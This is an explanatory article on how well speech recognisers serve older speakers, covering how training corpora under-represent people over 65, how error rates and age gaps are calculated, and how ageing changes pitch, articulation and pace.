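# Older Speakers in Training Data and How Well Speech Systems Understand Them

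## How does a machine learn to recognise speech, and how are its mistakes counted?

Automatic speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text. It is used in dictation programs, live captions, car controls and voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. Developers train it on a corpus, a collection of recordings with transcripts. Most corpora include few people over 65 and even fewer over 75, although the older population is growing. Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* that people aged 65 and over made up more than 15% of the US population, and they expected the world as a whole to reach that share by 2050.

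Studies disagree about how much this scarcity harms older users. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) write in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* that recognisers tend to do worse for children and older adults than for the middle-aged, and they name the make-up of the training data as the primary cause. But when Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) compared earlier studies in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, they found agreement only about children, while the results for older adults varied widely. The question is hard to settle partly because of what an error rate measures and which speakers a study classes as old.

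### One request, from wake word to reply

Suppose a woman of 80 says to the device in her kitchen, "Alexa, remind me to take my pills at nine." Her first word is the wake word, the phrase that switches a voice assistant on. The device has to pick it out from other kitchen sounds all day while using little power, so engineers split the job. In the design Apple describes for Siri, a small model scores the incoming sound continuously and discards whatever lacks the phrase. A larger model then re-checks the candidates. On personal devices such as phones, another model compares the voice with samples the owner recorded during set-up. Each check needs a threshold. The group-conversation agent in *Jarvis* (2026) passes sound to the second check only if it scores above 0.90. A strict threshold reduces false alarms but makes the device miss more genuine calls.

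Once the assistant is on, it has to detect when she has finished speaking. This is called endpointing, and it usually relies on silence. A small model labels each short slice of sound as speech or not speech, and a timer runs while there is no speech. The *Jarvis* agent ends the turn after 500 milliseconds of silence. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of eleven voice agents, aimed for a threshold of about 800 milliseconds in three of them. If the woman says "remind me to take my pills at" and then pauses for a second to think of the time, either setting cuts her off.

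Developers know about this problem. The voice assistant in *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) also checks whether the words so far make a finished turn and whether the transcript has stopped changing, which lowers the risk of ending the turn too early. When Amazon previewed a version of Alexa built on a large language model (the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots), it promised a recogniser that adjusts to natural pauses and hesitation, but it gave no figures.

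Speech recognition runs while she talks and produces a line of text. The system then interprets the text. Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, explained for Amazon that the older Alexa did this by turning the words into a structured intent, which here would be roughly an action (set a reminder), a subject (pills) and a time (nine). In the newer Alexa+, according to Amazon, large language models handle the request and call the services that carry it out. Speech synthesis then reads the reply aloud.

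Every step after recognition depends on the transcript. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) stress in *Back to Basics* that voice agents use it to trigger tools and carry out actions, so the difference between "delete" and "delete all" matters a good deal. A language model may be able to guess that "take my bills" should have been "take my pills", but it cannot recover "nine" when it has been transcribed as "night".

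Some recent systems drop the transcript. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes a move from the chain of separate steps towards models that take in sound and produce sound directly. *Voila* (Shi, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for this move. The delays in a chain often add up to several seconds, whereas people usually answer each other in under 300 milliseconds, and text loses the tone of voice. Duplex systems also process incoming speech while they talk. *Voice Agents* (2026) explains that they can therefore handle turn-taking as part of generating the answer, without a separate decision beforehand. Four of the eleven agents in *VAmoS Bench* worked directly from speech to speech. Such a model can still mistake "nine" for "night", but the mistake is harder to find and count without a transcript. Most of the research on older speakers concerns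 recognisers that write text.

### What a recogniser learns from

The classic method uses recordings paired with correct transcripts. The model produces its own text for each recording, a formula measures how much that text differs from the transcript, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The program repeats this over the whole corpus.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. Whisper converts sound into a series of snapshots, each covering 25 milliseconds and starting 10 milliseconds after the start of the previous one. Each snapshot records the energy in 80 frequency bands. One half of the model, the encoder, turns the snapshots into a compact description of the sound. The other half, the decoder, writes the text piece by piece, basing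 each piece on both the sound and the text so far. The model therefore learns which sounds go with which words and which words tend to follow one another. Learning word sequences helps when the sound is unclear, but it can also lead to hallucination, in which the transcript contains fluent text that nobody said.

Careful transcripts are expensive, so some developers use less careful ones that already exist. Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet, and accepted that many of the transcripts would be imperfect. An academic corpus typically held about 1,000 hours.

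The other way is to start with untranscribed audio. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, hid about half of each recording from the model and trained it to pick out the true content of each hidden stretch from among decoys taken from elsewhere in the same recording. This teaches the model a lot about the structure of speech, but not how to transcribe it. It learns that from a smaller set of transcribed recordings. After training on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio and just ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 short recordings), the model had a word error rate of 4.8% on the easier part of LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks. With 960 hours of transcribed speech, the rate was 1.8%.

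The untranscribed audio in that experiment came from audiobooks, as did the test recordings, so the model had already processed a great deal of similar speech. Needing only ten minutes of transcribed speech could help groups with few recordings, but the experiment doesn't show how well this would work for voices that are mostly missing from the untranscribed audio.

That last step, from general training to a particular use, is an example of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of recordings. Fine-tuning can teach a new task, as it did there, or correct unwanted behaviour. Early versions of Whisper tended to insert a guess at the speaker's name, because many internet transcripts include one. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the model on transcripts without names. Fine-tuning can also adapt a recogniser to an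 accent, a profession's vocabulary or an age group.

Fine-tuning can also fit a model too closely to the new recordings. Radford and colleagues found that recognisers trained on LibriSpeech matched or beat a human on that corpus but made roughly twice as many errors as the human on others. A recogniser fine-tuned on forty older people reading sentences in a quiet room might improve mostly on read speech recorded in similar conditions.

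Current systems combine these methods at a much larger scale. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser for Mandarin, English and a range of Chinese dialects, which the Chinese company Tencent trained on tens of millions of hours of speech. That was too much to transcribe by hand, so several existing recognisers each produced a transcript, a voting procedure merged the versions, and filters removed the unreliable ones. Tencent then fine-tuned the recogniser, giving extra weight to dialects and difficult recording conditions. Whisper's developers, by contrast, tried to remove machine-made transcripts from their data.

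Machine-made transcripts could be a problem for older speakers. If the voting recognisers tend to make the same mistakes on a certain kind of voice, those mistakes will end up in the transcripts. If the recognisers disagree, a filter may discard the recording. More hours of recordings therefore need not mean more usable examples of that voice. Yin and colleagues don't break down their training data by age, so it is unknown whether this happened in their case.

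### Counting the errors

The standard measure is the word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words substituted, D the number deleted (spoken but missing from the output), I the number inserted (in the output but never spoken), and N the number of words spoken.

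In the kitchen example, leaving out the wake word, the woman says "remind me to take my pills at nine" and the recogniser writes "remind me to take my bills at night". It makes two substitutions, no deletions and no insertions in eight spoken words, so the word error rate is 2/8, or 25%. The transcript would produce the wrong reminder even though three quarters of the words are correct.

If the output had been "remind me to take the pills at nine", the rate would have been 12.5%, and the reminder would still have worked. "Remind me to take my pills at five" also scores 12.5%, but the reminder would be set for the wrong time. Tabrej and colleagues point out that the measure treats all errors alike, however much they change the meaning.

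The rate can exceed 100%, because nothing limits the number of inserted words. If someone says "yes" and the recogniser writes "yes thank you very much", four insertions divided by one spoken word gives a rate of 400%.

For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, researchers usually count characters, since written Chinese and Japanese do not mark word boundaries with spaces. The character error rate uses the same formula with characters in place of words. Insertions can push this rate above 100% too. When Tay and colleagues put short bursts of noise between stretches of conversation, the average character error rate of seven recognisers reached 138.7% in Japanese and 140.5% in Korean. Character and word error rates are not interchangeable. The pills request has 27 letters, and turning "pills" and "nine" into "bills" and "night" takes four single-letter edits, so the same output has a word error rate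 of 25% and a character error rate of about 15%.

Formatting can also distort the count. If a recogniser writes "9" where the transcript has "nine", a simple scoring program counts an error that no person would care about. Radford and colleagues therefore standardised spelling and punctuation before scoring, which alone cut the word error rate by up to half on several test sets. Two studies that standardise their text differently can report quite different error rates for the same recogniser.

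The kind of speech makes a larger difference. Conversational speech, which is unscripted, is harder to recognise at any age than read speech, which people read aloud from a prompt. The seven recognisers that Tay and colleagues tested averaged a word error rate of 4.1% on clean recordings of read English and 19.9% on conversational English. Comparing older people's conversations with younger people's read speech would therefore show a large difference even if age had no effect.

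The main figure here is the age gap, which is the error rate of older speakers minus that of a named comparison group, in percentage points. If older speakers have a word error rate (WER) of 15% and speakers in their thirties have 10%, the age gap is 5 points. Some researchers report a different measure, called the "WER gap". Herron and colleagues' version expresses each group's error rate as a percentage above or below the average for the whole data set, then subtracts the lowest figure from the highest. In the example above, if the two groups have equal numbers of speakers, the average is 12.5%, the groups are 20% above and 20% below it, and the "WER gap" is 40. Reading that 40 as percentage points would overstate the difference eightfold.

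The average error rate also depends on whether it is calculated across words or across speakers. Suppose one older speaker says 900 words with an error rate of 5%, and another says 100 words with an error rate of 45%. Pooling their words gives 90 errors in 1,000, or 9%, which is fairly close to the first speaker's rate but far below the second's. Herron and colleagues recommend calculating each speaker's rate first and then averaging those rates, which gives 25%.

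Researchers often describe improvement as a relative reduction, which is the fall in error as a share of the starting error. A fall from 40% to 20% is a relative reduction of 50%, and so is a fall from 4% to 2%. The percentage can make a small change look bigger than it is. Yin and colleagues report a character error rate of 6.25% on a test set that mixes children with older adults, compared with 6.43% for the best competing system. The difference is 0.18 percentage points, or 2.8% in relative terms. They note that this does not establish an improvement for either group, because the test set mixes the two.

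Reducing every group's error rate by the same proportion also leaves some inequality between groups. If a new model halves the error rate for older speakers from 20% to 10% and for younger speakers from 10% to 5%, the age gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, but the rate for older speakers is still twice as high.

### Who counts as older

An age gap also depends on where "older" begins. Drawing on earlier research on ageing and technology, Park and colleagues divide later life into the youngest old (65–74), the middle old (75–84) and the oldest old (85 and over). Tay and colleagues count English speakers as older from 50, while other speech studies start at 55, 60 or 65.

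How a study groups speakers by age can hide or reveal an effect. Voices change little during middle age, as Herron and colleagues note, and the changes that might cause recognition errors mostly come later. Suppose a study has a group of 100 speakers "aged 50 and over". Eighty are in their fifties and sixties and have an error rate of 8%, the same as younger adults. The other 20 are over 80 and have an error rate of 20%. The group average is 10.4%, so a study that reports only the average will find an age gap of 2.4 percentage points, even though the gap for people over 80 is 12 points.

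Below, "older speakers" means people aged 65 and over, unless a different threshold is given for a study. "Oldest speakers" means people aged 85 and over.

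## How many older people are in the data?

Park and colleagues looked for older people in 92 sets of face images by checking each set's documentation for age-related information. Other researchers had compiled the list of sets from academic papers on facial recognition. Only 24 sets had any such information. Five explicitly included people over 65, and only one, the Iranian Face Database, included anyone as old as 85. It covers 616 people aged 2 to 85, about five of whom were over 80.

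"Five out of 92" may undercount the sets that include older people, because the 68 sets with no reported ages may well contain some older faces. Of the 12 sets that listed the age of their oldest person, five included someone over 65, and the average age of the oldest person was 56. The typical person was much younger, with an average age of about 25 in the few sets that published one.

Park and colleagues chose faces as a case study. They asked whether recordings for voice recognition also leave out older adults but did not answer the question, so speech data sets need a separate count. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, cite the five out of 92 as evidence about large data sets in general, without mentioning that the sets contained faces.

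### What speech corpora disclose

Older speakers can't be counted in most speech corpora because the speakers' ages aren't given. *Right the Docs* (Reid and Williams, 2023) compared the documentation of nine voice data sets chosen to differ in purpose and origin. Eight gave the speakers' gender, but only one, Mozilla's Common Voice, gave their ages. The others included LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM, a corpus of recorded talks. Nine sets chosen this way can't give a rate for the whole field, but developers use some of them heavily.

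The large models are no more open. Whisper's training data are not public, as Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, a study of how speech models represent individual sounds. WavLM, another model that learns from untranscribed audio, and the largest version of wav2vec 2.0 both trained on audiobooks read by LibriVox volunteers. LibriSpeech draws on the same volunteers, and its documentation gives their gender but not their age. Tencent's report on Hy ASR 3.0 has no breakdown by age either. An outsider cannot work out how much of the training speech for any of these four models came from people over 65.

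### A count for Common Voice

Common Voice is the exception. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, and other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches its text. Contributors can choose to state their age by decade. According to Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), the English collection held 3,766 hours of speech from 99,724 people in March 2026. Among clips with a stated age, the breakdown by age is as follows.

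| Age of speaker | Clips | Share of clips with a stated age | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 151,017 | 9.1% | 3,237 |
| Twenties | 639,952 | 38.6% | 11,493 |
| Thirties | 357,223 | 21.6% | 5,348 |
| Forties | 240,317 | 14.5% | 2,631 |
| Fifties | 133,561 | 8.1% | 1,584 |
| Sixties | 114,052 | 6.9% | 910 |
| Seventies | 17,522 | 1.1% | 365 |
| Eighties | 2,427 | 0.15% | 55 |
| Nineties | 305 | 0.02% | 11 |

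Version 26.0 has since come out, but it is unlikely to have changed these shares much. Mozilla Common Voice's announcement of that version, *Release live*, does not list English among the fastest-growing languages. The English collection also grew by only 1.3% between *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* and the release in the table, two releases later.

A representation ratio compares such shares with the population:

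representation ratio = share of recordings / share of population

A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of the corpus equals its share of the population, and 0.5 means it is half that. For people aged 65 and over, we can only estimate a range for Common Voice, because it groups all speakers in their sixties together. Older speakers supplied between 1.2% of the clips with a stated age, if everyone in that band was under 65, and 8.1%, if everyone in it was 65 or over. Park and colleagues put older people's share of the United States population at 15% or more. Using 15%, the ratio is between 0.08 and 0.54. Counting half of the sixties clips as coming from people 65 or over gives about 4.7% of the clips and a ratio of 0.3.

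According to the table, people in their eighties and nineties together supplied 0.16% of the clips. Park and colleagues cite census figures showing that 1.9% of Americans were 85 or over in 2010. Even if all of those clips came from people 85 or over, the ratio of that group's share of the clips to its share of the population would be at most 0.09.

The American population is a rough basis for comparison. Only 22% of the clips carry a US accent label, and the world as a whole is younger than the United States, so a worldwide comparison would give a higher ratio. But the 15% is a share of everyone, including small children, who don't contribute to Common Voice, and leaving them out would lower the ratio.

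Missing ages are a bigger problem. In version 25.0, 35.7% of clips and 76.8% of speakers have no stated age. The ratio assumes that people who skipped the question have the same spread of ages as those who answered it, and nobody can check this from the published table. The two percentages are also easy to confuse. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026), which used version 23.0, reports that 36% of speakers had no age, but that figure matches the share of clips, and the share of speakers is about twice as high.

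The average clip lasts 5.3 seconds, so people in their eighties and nineties supplied roughly four of the about 2,400 hours of speech with a stated age. People aged 70 and over supplied about 30 hours in total. Corpora made specifically for older speakers, such as the Korean *VOTE400* (2021) and the Mandarin *SeniorTalk* (2025), can offer more. *SeniorTalk* has 55.5 hours from 202 people aged 75 and over.

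From people's sixties onwards, the number of clips also falls faster than the number of speakers. Contributors in their sixties recorded about 125 clips each on average, and those in their seventies about 48. Differences between individuals are much larger. *Speech-based Age and Gender Prediction with Transformers* uses a part of Common Voice in which speakers had an average of 55 clips, with a standard deviation of almost 297. A few people must have recorded far more than everyone else, which is why that 2023 study took no more than 20 clips from any speaker. The 6.9% share for people in their sixties may therefore depend heavily on a few voices. A recogniser learns less about how voices vary at that age from a thousand clips of one 67-year-old than from ten clips from each of a hundred people.

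Collections in other languages can have a much smaller share of older speakers. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that in version 23.0 of the Pashto collection, which had about 108,000 clips, 37% of contributors were in their twenties and 15% in their thirties. By version 24.0 the collection had grown more than twentyfold, to 2.4 million clips. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) reports that people in their twenties and thirties had recorded 79% of those clips, and people aged 60 and over less than 0.1%. The two breakdowns may not be strictly comparable, since the first is by contributor and the second by clip.

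### Where the age bands stop

Even when a corpus includes speakers' ages, its age bands may not show much about later life. Fair-speech, from Meta, and the Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset are both meant for testing whether recognisers work equally well for different groups. Both contain short smart-speaker commands recorded by paid participants. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) list both datasets' age bands in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*.

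| Corpus | Kind of speech | Age bands | Band or bands for older speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (English) | Read sentences | Decades, from teens to nineties | Part of the sixties band, then 70s, 80s and 90s |
| Fair-speech | Voice commands | 18–22, 23–30, 31–45, 46–65 | None beyond 65 |
| Sonos | Voice commands | 9–16, 17–28, 29–41, 42–54, 55–100 | Within 55–100 |
| OK Aura | Wake word | Top band 51+ | Within 51+ |
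| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | None stated | Unknown |
| TED-LIUM | Talks | None stated | Unknown |

Fair-speech has nobody over 65, so a study using it can't measure how well a recogniser understands a 75-year-old, whether or not the study finds an age gap. Sonos puts its oldest speakers in a single band covering 46 years, while none of its other bands covers more than 13. A 56-year-old who is still working and a 95-year-old therefore get the same published label. OK Aura's top band starts at an even younger age.

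Face data sets have similar labels. Park and colleagues found one whose oldest category was "31 and above" and another that sorted people into "young" and "old". Researchers can also lose detail about age by merging bands. Olijslager and colleagues reduced Common Voice's decades to three groups, Young, Adult and Senior, partly because listeners often can't hear the difference between neighbouring decades. That is reasonable for speakers aged 35 and 45, but the merger also removed the distinction between speakers in their eighties and younger members of the Senior group, which had only 601 speakers, 5.4% of the total.

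### How the oldest speakers drop out of tests

Having too few older speakers in the training data might cause errors, and having too few in the test data makes those errors hard to detect. In Common Voice 8.0, the shortage was worse in the test data. According to the figures in *Acoustic models of Brazilian Portuguese Speech based on Neural Transformers* (2023), which also used the English collection, people in their sixties, seventies and eighties supplied 10% of the training clips with a stated age but only 3.5% of the test clips. That 3.5% was 79 clips, or around seven minutes of speech at the usual clip length, compared with 1,414 clips from teenagers and people in their twenties.

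A developer who scored a recogniser on that test set would hardly notice if it performed poorly for older people. If the error rate for those 79 clips rose from 10% to 30%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.7 percentage points, assuming all clips were of equal length. Reporting the older group separately would reveal the change, but an error rate based on seven minutes of speech is imprecise, and a few unusual speakers could change it a lot.

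Fairness studies report groups separately, and many try to make the groups equal in size. When one group is small, researchers have to discard speakers from the larger groups or leave the small one out. The 2023 study of age and gender prediction discarded many of the speakers in their twenties from TIMIT, a corpus of 630 Americans reading sentences. This made the proportions more even but added no older speakers.

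*FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six programs meant to tell human speech from synthetic speech wrongly flag some people's voices as artificial. Its comparison by age used American-accented speakers from Common Voice 16.1, with 8,900 clips for each gender in each decade of age. It excluded speakers in their seventies, eighties and nineties because they had too few clips.

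Smaller groups would have let the study keep more decades, but would have made the results less precise for everyone. The missing decades matter because most of the programs falsely accused teenagers and people in their sixties more often than people of the ages in between, and the study has no data on whether the rate keeps climbing after 70. These programs are not speech recognisers, so the result doesn't establish an age gap in recognition, but it does show how a study can find a problem in its oldest group and lack the data to follow it to older ages.

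The same study suggests that the shortage begins at age 70. Among American-accented speakers in Common Voice 16.1, people in their sixties were one of the three largest age groups, along with people in their twenties and thirties, but the numbers fell steeply at 70. In version 25.0, people in their sixties supplied 85% of all clips from people aged 60 and over. A study that defines its older group as "60 and over" may therefore have plenty of clips, with almost all of them coming from people in their sixties.

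Herron and colleagues dropped the oldest group from their study of speech sounds for another reason. They used Sonos and merged its middle age bands into a single adult group, since voices change little over those years. They then removed the 55–100 band because it might be so mixed that it would add noise to the adult group, which left 951 speakers. The decision is easy to defend given the labels they had, as an average over those 46 years would have been hard to interpret. But the "age gap" they report is between children and adults under 55, and readers could easily mistake it for evidence about older speakers.

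### Why there are so few

Recruitment probably explains much of the shortage. *From Scarcity to Scale* suggests that the Pashto collection's speakers are so young because online volunteering mainly attracts younger people who already use the internet a lot, and warns that the imbalance could become permanent without efforts to reach others. Recruiting at universities creates a similar bias, and a quarter of the face datasets with age information drew on undergraduates, who were close at hand. Park and colleagues add that developers often don't think of older adults as users of new technology, and that the web holds less of their data to collect. The lack of web data could also affect Whisper, which was trained on audio from the internet, but this is a guess without access to the recordings.

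Developers who cannot afford to buy voice data use existing free corpora, whatever mix of ages those contain. One of the people Reid and Williams interviewed, who works on open-source software, had looked into buying voice data and found that suppliers wanted tens of thousands of dollars.

The imbalance is hard to notice when speakers' ages aren't recorded. Another interviewee had worked with a popular data set for a while before noticing, by listening to it, that all the voices were North American. The paper describing the data set did mention this, but most of the documentation that Reid and Williams examined would not have helped someone check speakers' ages. There is no agreed format for describing voice data. One team told them that it had copied the structure of a well-known data set without much thought, which would leave out age if the original had no field for it.

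Asking for exact ages can raise privacy concerns, and a volunteer project that requires them may lose contributors. Data sets with reliable ages also tend to be small. Face data sets whose makers collected ages from people in person averaged 315 people, while those whose makers worked out ages from public information, such as celebrities' birth dates, averaged about 169,000. Park and colleagues recommend recording exact ages where possible and otherwise using the age bands of a national census. Census bands would let anyone calculate a representation ratio without the guesswork that Common Voice's sixties band requires.

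The population is also ageing, while existing corpora stay the same. Park and colleagues cite census projections in which the share of Americans aged 65 and over rises from 13.0% in 2010 to 20.2% in 2050, and the share aged 85 and over rises from 1.9% to 4.3%. A corpus that matched the population perfectly in 2010 would have a representation ratio of 0.64 for older speakers and 0.44 for the oldest by 2050. Its recordings might also be less typical of older people by then, because the way people age changes as they live longer.

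## How does ageing change speech, and why would a model trained on younger adults mishear it?

The shortage of older speakers in the data does harm mainly because they sound different from other people. To speak, a person pushes air from the lungs through the larynx, where two folds of tissue called the vocal folds open and close many times a second and produce a buzz. The throat, mouth and nose filter that buzz, and movements of the tongue, jaw and lips change the filter to make different vowels and consonants.

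As people age, their chest walls stiffen, their vocal folds become drier and stiffer and may not close completely, and their tongues weaken, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for ageing voices* (Vipperla, 2011). In studies Vipperla reviews, older people's diaphragms produced 25% less pressure than younger people's, and the air left in the lungs after breathing out grew by about 40% between the ages of 20 and 70.

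### Pitch, roughness and loudness

Pitch depends on how many times per second the vocal folds open and close, measured in hertz (Hz). Women's voices usually get lower after menopause. Vipperla gives a drop of 10–15 Hz, and a meta-analysis by Ardura Martínez and Lã (2022) found a drop of about one semitone, which is 11 Hz for a voice at 200 Hz. Studies of men agree less. Some found that men's pitch falls until about 60 and then rises, while others found drops of 40–60 Hz in both sexes. *Age-related changes in fundamental frequency and formants* (Harrington, Palethorpe and Watson, 2007) compared recordings of the same four people made 29 to 50 years apart and found lower pitch in the later ones.

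*How does our voice change as we age?* (Rojas, Kefalianos and Vogel, 2020) reviewed 47 studies of healthy people over 50 and pooled measurements from 1,475 participants. People in their eighties had a higher pitch than people in their sixties. They also had more jitter (variation in the length of successive vocal-fold cycles) and shimmer (variation in the loudness of those cycles) than people in their sixties or seventies. Both make a voice sound rough. A study that stops at 75 may therefore miss much of the change. The exact figures are tentative, because the studies used different equipment and often described their participants poorly.

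Listeners in the reviewed studies rated older voices as rougher, breathier, more strained and less steady. The unsteadiness includes tremor, a slower wavering of the voice. According to Vipperla, between young adulthood and old age the standard deviation of pitch more than doubles in men and rises by over 70% in women.

The evidence on loudness is mixed. Tay and colleagues list a weaker voice among the effects of ageing, and vocal folds that leak air would cause this. But research cited by Vipperla found that men over 70 speak more loudly in conversation, while women's loudness hardly changes. People with hearing loss may raise their voices to compensate, although some older people without hearing loss also speak more loudly.

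Recordings of US Supreme Court hearings allow several measurements on the same speakers. Vipperla's thesis and an earlier article, *Ageing Voices* (Vipperla, Renals and Frankel, 2010), compared 23 men aged 30–45 with 10 men aged 60–85, whose average age was 68.

| Measurement | Men aged 30–45 | Men aged 60–85 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | 143.9 Hz | 128.0 Hz | −11% |
| Jitter | 1.89% | 2.41% | +28% |
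| Shimmer | 10.73% | 11.33% | +6% |
| Noise relative to the regular part of the voice | 0.21 | 0.21 | None |
| Area covered by the vowels | 54,600 Hz² | 39,900 Hz² | −27% |
| Average length of a speech sound | 81.0 ms | 90.8 ms | +12% |

The noise figure, which breathiness would raise, was the same in both groups, so healthy men in their sixties don't necessarily sound breathy. The jitter and shimmer values are higher than a clinic would normally report because they come from short vowels in a noisy courtroom. But both groups spoke in similar conditions, so the differences between them are still informative.

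### Articulation, pace and pauses

The "area covered by the vowels" describes how distinct they are. The mouth and throat strengthen certain frequencies, called formants, and the two lowest largely determine which vowel a listener hears. Plotting these two against each other gives each vowel a position on a chart. The older men's vowels covered a smaller area, which would happen if the tongue and jaw moved less from their resting positions.

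Other studies disagree about vowels. Moreno-Torres and Nava (2020), in *Consonant and vowel articulation accuracy in younger and middle-aged Spanish healthy adults*, cite a study of 53 people aged 20 to 92 that found no significant change in formants. Their own results suggest that consonants decline first. Moreno-Torres and Nava asked 29 younger adults (average age 22) and 27 middle-aged adults (average age 55) to repeat real and invented Spanish words. Phoneticians marked 4.8% of the middle-aged group's consonants in the invented words as wrong, compared with 2.0% of the younger group's.

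Some of those slips could have come from mishearing or forgetting an invented word. Moreno-Torres and Nava removed the mispronounced items and trained a recogniser on the rest, with nearly equal numbers of speakers from each group. It recognised the two groups' real words about equally well. It did worse on the middle-aged group's consonants in the invented words, but not on their vowels. This suggests a small loss of precision by the mid-fifties, although it is weak evidence about people over 75.

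Pace changes more consistently. Vipperla cites several studies in which older people spoke or read 20–25% more slowly. The difference was smaller for the men in court. In his recordings of people reading Japanese newspaper sentences, the average speech sound lasted 27% longer in men aged 60 and over than in younger men, and 20% longer in women aged 60 and over than in younger women. These figures exclude silences. Older speakers also pause more often and for longer, so their sentences take even more time. Slower muscles probably explain part of this, but some older people may slow down on purpose to make themselves clearer.

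### Which changes cause recognition errors?

A change that a human listener notices easily may have little effect on a recogniser. Vipperla and colleagues altered 400 recordings from eight younger adults. When they increased the jitter until the voices sounded very hoarse, the word error rate rose only from 32.1% to 32.4%, which could have been chance. Adding shimmer did not change the rate. Lowering the pitch by 10% raised it to 33.2%, a small but statistically significant increase. The gap between older and younger speakers on the same recogniser was 10 percentage points, so these changes could explain only a small part of it.

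One reason is that the recogniser's first processing step removed much of the information about the vocal folds and kept mainly the effect of the mouth and throat. Whisper's input may preserve more detail about the voice, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a current model.

Articulation seems to matter more. For each of 40 English speech sounds, Vipperla and colleagues measured how well the men's recordings fitted what the recogniser had learned, mostly from younger adults. The fit was worse for the older men on every sound, and the difference was statistically significant on all but one. Recognition of the vowel in "cow" fell from 73.2% to 57.5%, but recognition of "g" rose from 67.9% to 73.3%.

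Slow speech can also cause errors, because a recogniser trained on shorter sounds may split one long sound into several. Vipperla took recognisers trained on older Japanese speakers and replaced only their duration parameters with those learned from younger speakers. Inserted words rose from 6.3% to 7.5% for older men and from 4.3% to 4.6% for older women. In tests of Whisper and YouTube captions on lectures, *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates Across Thousands* (2023) also traced the difference in error rates between slow and fast speakers mainly to inserted words.

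Slow speech does not reliably predict recognition errors for individual speakers, though. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), the system made the most errors on the two fastest speakers, at 6.0 and 6.4 syllables per second, but the fewest on someone who was also fairly fast, at 5.7. It made relatively few errors on speakers who articulated very precisely. No single feature consistently predicted the error count, and combinations explained some of the extreme cases better.

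### What often comes with age

Older people are more likely to have illnesses that affect speech. Young, Rochon and Mihailidis (2016), in *Exploratory analysis of real personal emergency response call conversations*, distinguish natural ageing, which slows movement and reduces attention span and memory, from conditions such as stroke, Parkinson's disease and dementia, which can change speech further. Suppose a speech system's error rate is 10% for younger adults, 12% for healthy older adults and 40% for older adults with such a condition. If one older person in ten has a condition, the average for older people is 14.8%. Healthy ageing then accounts for only 2 of the 4.8 percentage points between the age groups.

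Missing teeth and a dry mouth may also affect speech, although Vipperla expects their effect to be small. Unless researchers record who wears dentures, they can't separate the effect of dentures from that of an ageing tongue or jaw. Hearing loss raises a similar problem, since it can change how loudly people speak.

Dialect depends on when and where someone grew up. Older speakers may keep regional pronunciations that younger people have dropped, and a recogniser may mishear these whatever the speaker's age. Tay and colleagues reduced the influence of dialect by hand-picking older speakers' recordings in which the main difficulty was an aged voice. However, the voices in that sample may have aged more than is usual for the speakers' ages.

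Word choice also affects recognition. Vipperla used recordings of 24 people aged 18–29 and 26 people aged 52–84 booking healthcare appointments through a simulated telephone-style system. He built a model of likely word sequences from each group's transcripts and tested it on the other group. The younger group's vocabulary lacked 15.6% of the words the older group said, while the older group's vocabulary lacked only 1.4% of the words the younger group said. A recogniser limited to the younger group's vocabulary would have had trouble with those missing words even if it handled older voices perfectly.

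Young and colleagues cite research in which older users also talked to speech systems more as they would to a person, for example by saying "please" and "thank you". This may be a habit of a generation that first used these systems late in life. People who reach 75 in 2050 will have used them for decades and may speak to them differently.

### Following the same people as they age

Most studies compare older people with younger people born decades later, so they can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. Following the same people over time avoids this problem, because their year of birth and childhood dialect stay the same. *Longitudinal study of ASR performance on ageing Voices* (Vipperla, Renals and Frankel, 2008) followed seven Supreme Court justices in good health. The recordings started in 1999, when the youngest was about 60, and the oldest was 87 by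 the end. The researchers trained a speech recogniser on 90 hours of speech by advocates, whom they assumed to be 25 to 55 years old, and tested it on about 200 utterances per justice per year.

The word error rate was 36.4% for other advocates and 47.8% for the justices. The recogniser used statistical methods that neural networks have since replaced, so these figures are not a fair measure of current systems. The trend within each person is more useful. A straight line fitted to each justice's yearly error rates sloped upwards for all seven, and the increase was statistically significant for three. If each line had been equally likely to slope up or down, independently of the others, all seven would have sloped up less than 1% of the time.

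Something other than ageing could have raised all seven lines together, such as a change in the subjects of the cases. The court's recording equipment stayed the same, so that can't be the cause. Yearly error rates for the younger advocates would have been a good check, because they should have stayed flat if ageing was the cause, but the study gives only an overall figure for them.

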